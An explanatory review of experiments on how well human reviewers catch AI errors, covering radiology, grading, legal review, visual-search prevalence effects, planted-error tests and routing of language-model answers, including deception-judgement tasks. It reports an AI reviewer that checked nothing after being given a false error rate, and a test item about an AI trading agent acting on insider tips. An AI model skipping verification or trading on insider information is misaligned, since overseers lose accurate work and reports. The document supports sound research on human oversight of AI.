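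Predictions that were too low did much less damage than predictions that were too high by the same amount, and they helped when they were up to 60 points too low. (The +3.6 in the fourth row is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.) A low prediction could help if, for instance, the radiologist would otherwise have gone even lower. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring how radiologists think from this pattern, because the AI's error is related to both the true probability and the radiologist's own estimate. The overall trend also did not hold for every condition, and it reversed for two, including bacterial pneumonia.

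### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

The radiology experiment used the errors the AI happened to make. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) instead gave participants a score that was always wrong and varied only its stated source. They recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece and preregistered the experiment's design.

Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithmic grading system had. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

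Without review, the proposed mark would have been 3 points from the fair one. The table shows how far the marks still were from the fair one, on average, after teachers corrected them, and what share of the 3-point error the corrections removed.

| Proposed mark | Supposed source | Distance after review | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
| Too low | AI | 1.58 | 47% |
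| Too high | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| Too high | AI | 1.81 | 40% |

The teachers made the marks much fairer in every group. But on average they left about half or more of the error in place, even though they could have worked out the fair mark from the list. It is unclear how much of the remaining error came from the proposed mark, because no group graded the same work without one.

For marks that were too low, the AI label increased the remaining distance by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences among teachers and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted estimate is 0.10 to 0.50 points, or about 8% to 36%.

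The label made no clear difference for marks that were too high. The estimate was −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In an analysis of both groups together, the label's effect was significantly greater for harsh marks, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

The label had a smaller effect than the direction of the error. When the mark supposedly came from a colleague, teachers left 0.55 points more error in a generous mark than in a harsh one. A student with an unfairly low mark was therefore more likely to benefit from review, but less so if the teacher believed an AI had graded the work.

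Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. They had teachers rate the source on five qualities, and attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility (the shares overlap). This explanation is weak. The teachers gave the ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

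Since every proposed mark was wrong, the experiment also says nothing about how often teachers would spoil a right one.

### Law students checking debt cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* covers a more favourable case and does report how the AI performed alone. When a company that bought a debt sues and the debtor does not respond, a California court must check that the company's documents meet certain legal requirements before ruling against the debtor. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that judges whether a case meets each requirement and cites the passages it relies on. The reviewer can open the original page with the cited passage highlighted.

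They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes with help from a court attorney, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to 10 minutes per case, which gave 204 case reviews in each group. Three research assistants independently judged each case, and the majority judgment served as the reference answer.

Averaged across requirements, students with the AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and they took 25.9% less time. The table gives the percentage of right answers for each requirement. The last column is the difference between students with the AI and the AI alone, in percentage points.

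| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78 | 87 | 88 | +1 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 | +1 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 | +3 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88 | 92 | 93 | +1 |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 | +2 |
| Sworn declaration | 97 | 98 | 99 | +1 |
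| Request consistent with the complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 | −2 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.7 | 93.7 | +1.0 |

On average, students with the AI did better than either unaided students or the AI alone. But the AI alone had most of the same advantage over unaided students. Students with the AI outperformed it by about one percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, this difference means review removed about 14% of the AI's errors.

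According to the researchers, students caught most of the AI's mistakes. If so, they must also have changed a fair number of its right answers to wrong ones. The AI was wrong on 7.3% of requirements, so it gave almost 13 right answers for every wrong one. With a gap closed of 14%, a catch rate of 50% implies a wrong-override rate of nearly 3%, and a higher catch rate implies a higher wrong-override rate.

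Mistakes in the reference answers add to the uncertainty. The researchers used the majority answer among their assistants, who agreed with each other on 88% to 97% of cases for five requirements and on every case for the rest. Taking a majority removes some mistakes, but a one-point lead is small compared with how often the assistants disagreed.

Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people made. Students with the AI were slightly less accurate than the AI alone at judging whether the company's request matched its complaint, but they found about 17 of the 18 defective requests, compared with 11 for unaided students. Such a defect would reduce what the debtor has to pay, so a court might accept some unnecessary rejections to find more defects.

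The citations may help explain why this assistant worked well with people. Time savings were largest where reviewers had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. Once the assistant shows the page, a reviewer can check the date in seconds. A radiologist checking an AI's reading of a chest X-ray, however, has to interpret the same image that the AI used. The experiment did not include an assistant without citations, so how much they contributed is unknown.

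### Whether expertise helps

An expert reviewer might know the right answer more often or be better at recognising when the AI is wrong. The evidence for the first advantage is stronger.

Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict how much a radiologist gained from the AI. Nor did skill at reading X-rays without it. They measured this skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another. Using the same patients for both would have made weaker radiologists appear to gain more, mainly because of chance. Someone who happens to do badly on one set of X-rays will usually do better on the next, with or without an AI. With separate sets, the relationship between skill and gain was no longer significant.

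However, the radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were still more accurate with it. Average error with the AI ranged from about 8 points in the group with the smallest unaided errors to about 15 in the group with the largest. For an organisation that already has an AI, reviewers' accuracy with it matters most, so a skilled reviewer can be the best choice even if the AI helps him no more than it helps his colleagues.

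*Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* shows a similar ranking for doctors who looked for bleeding in the brain. With an AI, doctors from outside radiology classified 95.1% of patients correctly, board-certified radiologists 97.4% and neuroradiologists 98.7%. The AI raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in the first group, 2.8 in the second and a statistically insignificant 1.0 in the third. The neuroradiologists had few errors left to correct because they already classified 97.6% of patients correctly without the AI.

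Other studies find different patterns. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction* tested six radiologists on ultrasound data from patients with transplanted organs, and the more senior ones gained more from the AI. The AI alone had outperformed the unassisted radiologists by roughly 30%, and assistance raised their accuracy by 12% to 17%, so they probably still did worse than the AI. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

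These medical comparisons combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong, so they cannot distinguish a higher catch rate from a lower wrong-override rate. The grading experiment comes closer to isolating the catch rate, because every proposed mark was an error. In that experiment, the AI label's effect on harsh marks did not vary significantly with teaching experience. It was clearest among teachers who had a postgraduate degree, were under 51, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they do not suggest that reviewers who are better educated or more confident with technology are harder to mislead.

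How well reviewers know their own limits may matter more than their seniority. According to Agarwal and colleagues, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found that radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This fits the earlier point that confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy. An employer could test for this by asking reviewers how sure they are of each answer and comparing their confidence with how often they are right.

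### Staged errors and low stakes

No patient, pupil or debtor in these experiments depended on the participants' answers. This may have mattered less than one would expect in the radiology experiment, where offering some radiologists a chance to win $120 for accurate estimates made no significant difference to the AI's effect. The participants in that experiment were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients at Stanford. But the participants did not face a lawsuit for missing a condition, and that threat could make a radiologist more reluctant to overrule an AI that flags one.

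The teachers had weaker incentives, since the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Some may have accepted a mark that they would have questioned for one of their own pupils. But the list of right and wrong answers made the error much easier to find than it would be in an essay, and each teacher had only one piece of work to check. The 47% of error that teachers removed from harsh AI marks is therefore a poor guide to how much they would remove in a school. The comparison between the two labels is more reliable, because both groups worked under the same conditions.

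The law students had more time than the court's own attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case. They also had a checklist, which the court does not normally use, and they were stricter than the court even without the assistant. Under a four-minute limit, unaided reviewers might miss more defects, which would make the assistant look more useful. But hurried reviewers might also accept the assistant's recommendations without opening the cited pages, and their results would then approach those of the AI alone. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court that could show which effect is greater.

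Short experiments also miss how reviewers change with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. This could mean they had learned when the AI was right, or had stopped checking it as carefully.

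## Experiments on rare and planted errors

Every mark that the Greek teachers checked was wrong, and the AI in the hotel-review and bird experiments erred in 27% of cases. A good system errs much less often, so the catch rates measured in these experiments may not hold when only one decision in a hundred is wrong.

In the signal detection model, the best threshold for overriding the AI rises as errors become rarer, which is one reason reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If the benefit officials, with their sensitivity of 2.05, always used that threshold, they would catch 75% of the AI's wrong decisions when a third of its decisions were wrong, but only 11% when 1% were wrong. Real officials may also search less thoroughly once they stop expecting to find errors.

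### How rarity affects visual search

Much of the evidence comes from experiments where people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. If we treat an AI error as the target, prevalence corresponds to the AI's error rate. A miss then corresponds to an error the reviewer overlooks, and a false alarm to a correct decision the reviewer mistakes for an error.

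Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people search much less accurately when targets are rare. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff, reports that the participants in that study missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment, in which 20 people looked for tools among other everyday objects and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

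| Prevalence | Missed, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | Missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Without the correction key, people missed three times as large a share of the targets at 2% prevalence as at 50%, but their false alarms almost disappeared. In the signal detection model, these averages imply a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three prevalences and a threshold that rises from 2.46 at 50% to 3.24 at 2%. The close match in sensitivity is partly luck, because the false alarm rate of 0.06% at 2% prevalence represents only about six false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful, the best threshold would rise even more, from 1.87 to 2.91. By that standard, people were too reluctant to report a target at every prevalence, but they did not overreact to rarity.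 The same reluctance is dangerous at an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag needlessly.

Another explanation, from Fleck and Mitroff, is that in many of the misses people had seen the target but pressed "absent" out of habit before they could stop themselves. With the correction key, miss rates did not differ statistically significantly between prevalences. But only ten people had the key, and they still missed 4% of targets at the highest prevalence and 10% at the lowest, so some effect of rarity may remain. Such slips are more likely in a task where each answer takes less than three seconds than in an office where an official spends ten minutes on a file. If officials click through files quickly, their office could let them correct slips by recalling a letter before it goes out.

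*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%). The threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. Sensitivity did not differ reliably (0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift did not differ significantly between professionals and novices.

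Caruso and colleagues also describe a second threshold, which determines how long people search before they give up. *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) proposed these two thresholds. In the benefit office, one is how odd a wage slip must look before the official overrides the AI, and the other is how many wage slips he opens before he signs. The effect of prevalence also works in the other direction. People gave more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contained a target, according to Wolfe and Van Wert's abstract, which Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

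Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people were told after every image whether they were right. Benefits officials seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate how far their catch rate would fall. Without feedback, the shift can reverse. When people sort ambiguous items into categories and one category becomes rarer, they start to put items in it that they would previously have left out. Reviewing benefit decisions is partly this kind of task, because officials must judge whether a doubtful decision counts as wrong. If officials behaved the same way, they would override a larger share of the AI's right decisions as the AI improved.

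### Rare errors in professional work

In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same breast images in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers during clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. The cancers cannot explain the gap, but the settings may have differed in ways other than how common cancer was.

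Detection can also vary with the prevalence of each kind of target, not just with overall prevalence. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 kinds of prohibited item in bags found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An official might likewise catch the AI's usual mistake with back pay but overlook a misapplied exemption that he sees once a year, even if the AI makes plenty of errors overall.

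### Complacency towards reliable machines

Unlike most of these searches, research on automation monitoring studies people who can simply accept a machine's answer. Researchers use "complacency" to mean the tendency to check a machine less because it has been reliable. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared how people monitored automation with constant reliability and automation with varying reliability. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, summarises related work by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which experts lost their vigilance when automation was reliably right and recovered it when reliability varied.

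If this also holds in the benefit office, the AI's average error rate will not be enough to predict how many errors officials catch. They may check less carefully after months without a mistake than after a few weeks of frequent mistakes. Caruso and colleagues also list AI cues among the factors that shape the effect of rarity. Miss rates from baggage images are therefore a poor substitute for measuring an office's own catch rate.

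### How a planted-error test works

An office can measure both the catch rate and the wrong-override rate by adding known mistakes to its officials' work:

1. It collects applications for which it has independently established the right outcome.
2. In some of them, it replaces the AI's decision with a known mistake, such as a refusal that treats back pay as monthly income. In the others, which serve as controls, it keeps a right decision.
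3. It mixes both kinds into the ordinary files so that officials cannot recognise them, and holds back the letters.
4. It counts the planted errors that are right after review and the controls that are wrong after review.
5. It divides each count by the number of files of that kind and calculates a confidence interval for each rate.

Airports have used planted errors for many years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes threat image projection, a system that many countries require for baggage screening. The software inserts an image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that the image was artificial. The system records each screener's results, and anyone whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must attend further training.

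### How many planted errors a test needs

The number depends on how precisely the office wants to know the catch rate. If m is the acceptable margin of error on either side of the estimate, then for a 95% confidence interval:

planted errors needed ≈ 3.84 × c(1 − c) ÷ m²

If the catch rate is 50%, measuring it with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 planted errors, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384. The table shows the interval when officials catch half of the planted errors.

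| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30% to 70% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

A test with 20 planted errors can show that officials catch almost nothing, but not whether a new training course raised the catch rate from 45% to 55%. Covert tests at American airports, in which undercover agents tried to carry fake bombs past screeners, had a similar problem. Police Magazine (2007) reported that screeners failed 75% of 70 tests in Los Angeles and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. The 95% intervals are about 64% to 84% for Los Angeles and 49% to 70% for O'Hare. Both airports performed badly, but the tests were barely large enough to show which was worse.

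Estimating the wrong-override rate takes a much larger sample when the AI is accurate, because a small mistake in the estimate applies to a large number of right decisions. Suppose the true wrong-override rate is 2% and the office wants to estimate the gap closed to within 10 percentage points. Even if it already knew the catch rate exactly, it would need a sample of about 610 right decisions when the AI errs in 10% of cases and about 18,000 when it errs in 2%.

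The office can use ordinary files instead of preparing 18,000 control files. It needs to recheck only the decisions that officials changed, because an official can make a right decision wrong only by changing it. If officials catch half of the AI's errors, the office would recheck about 540 files.

These calculations treat every file as separate evidence, but if four officials review 400 planted errors, the results mostly show how those four work. Lijo simulated a study of time savings in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each. The 95% intervals that ignored differences between workers contained the true value only 88% of the time. An office should therefore spread its planted errors over many officials and use a method that allows for differences between them.

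It also has to decide how often to plant them. Planting 100 errors at a rate of one per 100 files takes 10,000 files. At one per ten files, the test would take only 1,000, but officials would meet errors far more often than usual.

### When planting changes the result

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets change how people search. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, with a target in 10% of the ordinary images. The researchers then added images that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. Some students saw these images scattered among the ordinary ones, which raised the overall prevalence to 25%. Others saw a separate block in which half the images had a target. Both groups found more targets in the ordinary images than they did without the additions, and false alarms stayed rare.

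A second experiment had two possible targets, a T and an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, people found more of that kind and no more of the other. A possible explanation comes from a third experiment, in which eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target the researchers had planted most often, but did not inspect more shapes in total.

An office that plants many errors will therefore tend to overestimate how many its officials catch when it plants none. If it plants only mistakes about back pay, it will also learn little about how well they catch misapplied exemptions. Planting many errors can also improve detection after the test ends. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which security agents examined five sets of bags. They became better at spotting weapons in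 the fourth set, which contained many, and stayed better in the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

The bias matters less if the office makes planting errors a permanent practice, as airports do, because the test conditions are then the working conditions. Planting can then also raise the catch rate. It is less clear whether it increases wrong overrides. Becker and colleagues found no significant rise in false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that earlier experiments with bursts of frequent targets did find one. Planting is also not necessarily the best remedy, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over double screening.

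### When planted errors are easier than real ones

A test can also mislead if the planted mistakes differ from the ones the AI makes. American aviation inspectors tested screeners with standard objects, such as guns, and with more realistic simulated bombs. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that the simulated bombs were harder to detect. In 1978, screeners missed 13% of the objects in compliance tests. The later failure rates of 60% and 75% came from different airports and a different period, so the kind of object can't explain the whole difference. Still, a regulator who relied on tests with guns alone could have greatly overestimated how many bombs screeners would detect.

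Ghanem proposes measuring this problem with a ratio:

reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ reviewer's miss rate on planted errors

Suppose officials miss 20% of planted errors but 50% of the AI's own errors. The ratio of the second miss rate to the first is 2.5. The planted-error test gives a catch rate of 80%, but the rate that matters is the 50% for the AI's own errors. A ratio above 1 can mean that the cases the AI gets wrong are also hard for its reviewers.

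To calculate the ratio, the office must find a sample of the AI's own errors, which is the laborious work that planting was meant to avoid. At an error rate of 1%, it would have to recheck about 10,000 decisions to find 100 errors. It could instead reuse errors found through appeals, which would be more realistic than invented ones but would include few wrong grants.

### An AI reviewer checking financial statements

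Planted errors can also test automated reviewers. Lijo ran such an experiment in 2026, and its results are evidence about AI reviewers, not people. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer had to look them up.

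Each brief contained either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or from another company. The reviewer could look up one line of a financial statement at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. Checking all nine lines counted as 27 minutes, so it was better than checking nothing if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

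When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked either every line or none. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. Partial checking would have had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

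Lijo then used 40 briefs with an error rate of 30% and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. It caught the error in 3 of the 12 briefs that contained one, compared with all 12 when it knew the true rate, and so left wrong figures in 22.5% of the 40 briefs. By the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

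A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked at a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. All the failures came from not looking, so being better at recognising wrong figures would not have prevented them.

The experiment shows that a false belief about the error rate can sharply reduce an AI reviewer's catch rate. It tested only one model, though, and a catch rate of 3 out of 12 errors has a wide interval, from about 9% to 53%. It also can't show what happens when errors are truly rare, because none of the briefs in the 2% condition contained an error. Lijo had also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the model that wrote the drafts made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs.

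## Experiments on checking language models and AI agents

Routing can limit review to the answers most likely to be wrong. Three linked studies that Rishub Jain worked on tested this on language models, with online workers checking the answers. Routing removed a useful share of the AI's errors in the first study and very few in the other two.

### Routing fact-checks by the AI's confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had judged every sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference answer.

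The AI was a version of Gemini trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting mistakes and took the most common verdict as the AI's answer. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 30 of 40 usable runs, the AI's answer was "accurate" with 75% confidence.

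The researchers also had 475 online workers check the sentences without seeing the AI's output. A single worker was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority answer of five or six workers was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7% for the majority. Either way, the workers were less accurate than the AI, which was right on 87.7% of the sentences.

The routing rule kept the AI's verdict when the AI was more than 62% confident and otherwise used the workers' majority verdict. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, closing 13% of the gap. The table shows why the rule worked. The figures in its last column are derived from the study's totals.

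| | Confidence of 62% or less | Confidence above 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 280 | 1,638 |
| AI right | 60.5% | about 92% |
| Majority of workers right | 71.3% | about 82% |
| AI errors | about 111 | about 125 |

The workers found the 280 low-confidence sentences harder than the others, but the AI's accuracy fell much further, so the workers did better than the AI on these sentences. Their verdicts would have added errors on the other 1,638. Because the workers never see the AI's 125 or so confident errors, even perfect checkers would have closed only 47% of the gap.

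Routing took less work than having people check everything, but it still took about two hours of work per net error removed. The workers gave about 25 verdicts an hour, so collecting five or six verdicts on each of the 280 sentences takes about 60 hours and removes a net total of about 30 errors.

The 89.3% may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result. Other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so this choice cannot explain the whole gain.

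### Showing evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They divided a new round of workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. Only the AI's search results and selected quotations, shown without its reasoning or verdict, made individual workers significantly more accurate on the 280 sentences.

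The next table shows the catch rate and wrong-override rate when each worker's answer counts as the final decision. The catch rate in the last row follows from the other figures for that group.

| What workers saw | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Accuracy | Gap closed on these sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 61.5% | 29% | 67.3% | 17% |
| Search results and quotations | 64.0% | 21% | 73.3% | 32% |
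| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | about 45% | 14% | 69.8% | 24% |

Workers who saw the AI's verdicts wrongly overturned the fewest right answers, but they also caught far fewer errors. They moved towards the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and it was wrong on 40% of these sentences. With only the quotations, workers kept more of the AI's right answers than they did unaided and caught at least as many of its errors. Quotations can help even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, because the worker can read the same passage and reach a different one.

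Workers relied too much on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that its output could mislead them. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus of an hour's pay to anyone who was right at least 80% of the time. The bonus raised the catch rate of unaided workers from about 61% to 67%, but workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied too much on the AI.

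Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict. This group was no more accurate than unaided workers, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. The format had twice as much text as the next longest, so many workers may have ignored the arguments.

Even workers who were shown quotations did better to check only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence. They caught 64% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode 21% of its right answers. At those rates, checking reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 24% of cases. The AI was wrong on 40% of the low-confidence sentences but on less than 8% of the rest. People would probably spoil fewer right answers on easier sentences, which would lower the break-even point. But in a later round that covered all 1,918 sentences, assisted workers who checked everything still did worse than the AI alone.

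The researchers repeated the version that included quotations, this time with 264 workers, to collect enough answers for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Routing sentences to these workers raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3% and closed 29% of the gap.

### How practice changed the benefit

Some of those 264 workers had taken part in earlier rounds, so they had more practice than the unaided workers whose result was 89.3%. The two-point difference could come from the quotations, the practice or both.

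In a third round, Jain and colleagues made the comparison fairer by recruiting again from the same pool and testing people with and without assistance at the same time. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Accuracy was 90.3% with routing to unaided workers and 90.5% with routing to workers who had quotations, so the quotations added 0.2 percentage points instead of 2.

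Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% without assistance. This is likely because practised workers could find good sources themselves and so gained little from the AI's, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. However, the researchers compared averages for the pool, and the more capable workers may have been more likely to come back.

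Routing itself did not fade. As the workers improved, it closed 21% of the gap without any assistance, compared with 13% at the start.

### A wider range of questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this success would carry over to other kinds of work. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, which covered fact searches, long reading passages, expert science questions and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. More than 420 online workers also answered the questions, at least three per question.

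The researchers left out one test that the AI had solved almost perfectly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and the other 952 to measure the results. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and the workers' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more right answers than the AI alone.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, or roughly 29% of the AI's errors. Routing achieved less than a twentieth of this possible benefit. The AI's confidence did not show which questions people would get right, so the routing rules left 93% to 99% of questions with the AI. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

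The study was too small to reliably detect a gain as slight as 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that if the true gain were 0.4 points, an experiment of this size would have detected it only 5.4% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5% that a standard significance test has when there is no effect. The result is therefore compatible with no benefit or with one somewhat larger than 0.4 points. Before the study, the researchers had calculated that they would need 1,500 questions to detect a gain as large as the one in the fact-checking study.

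They also looked separately at the questions on which the AI was least confident, taking the lowest tenth from most of the tests and the lowest fifth from one. Of these questions, 122 were in the part used to measure results. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| | Individual workers | Majority of workers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4 | 35.2 |
| People who saw the AI's two likeliest answers | 38.3 | 38.5 |
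| People who answered subtasks | 26.3 | 29.5 |
| AI alone | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| Oracle choosing between the AI and people alone | 49.7 | 53.3 |

When people saw two candidate answers, each with a short explanation, they became about as accurate as the AI but hardly more so. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it had answered incorrectly. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. People also tended to choose the first candidate and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

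In the subtask method, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left about a fifth for people. It then combined all the answers into one. The majority's accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on fact searches and from 37.5% to 62.5% on long passages. But the method produced no right answers on the 17 deception questions. The AI had split up the topic of each conversation, such as gardening, so none of the smaller questions were about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. This part of the study used between 4 and 46 questions from each test, so the size of these changes is very uncertain.

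Routing within the 122 questions reached at most 41.8% for majority answers. The gains from routing over the AI alone were significant in a statistical model of individual answers but not in a model of majority answers.

### Candidate answers and safety judgements

Shi and colleagues focused on judgements that matter for AI safety. They used 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. They compared 416 online workers, three per question, with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

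People working alone were almost as accurate as Sonnet here, at 62.5% against 65.3%. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, they corrected only 20.6% of its errors, compared with 36.7% alone, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 percentage points. This amounts to about 220 fewer errors corrected and about 190 more right answers matched. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

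The same happened when Gemini split the questions into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. People on their own corrected 36.2% of Gemini's errors, but only 21.8% with the subtasks, while their accuracy on the questions Gemini got right rose by 11.5 points. On one test, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly checking its answers.

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent overreliance by showing the candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. These steps made little difference on the hardest judgements. On deception-test questions where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who chose a candidate picked the right one.

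In one question from that test, an AI trading agent buys shares after receiving insider tips, then tells its manager about the tips in its report. The reference answer is that the report is not deceptive, and all three unaided workers agreed. Sonnet's output included both answers and an argument that the report was an attempt to hide the reason for the trade. All three workers who saw this output called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided workers.

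These comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the change, because the researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and their records do not show random assignment. Only 11 people gave the unassisted answers about the household robot, so one unusually careful person could noticeably change the result.

Data processing can also create a false difference. On a test of cultural knowledge, the researchers' software at first discarded 26% of unassisted answers because of their format, but less than 0.1% of answers from people with subtasks. This produced most of the subtasks' apparent advantage on that test until the researchers corrected it. The AI assistants also could not search the web, although the models in the comparison could do so on two factual tests. When people saw candidate answers on one of these tests, their accuracy fell by 26 points.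 With an assistant that could search, the drop might have been much smaller.

Routing recovered little of what people could contribute. The researchers tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even with the best routing policy for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

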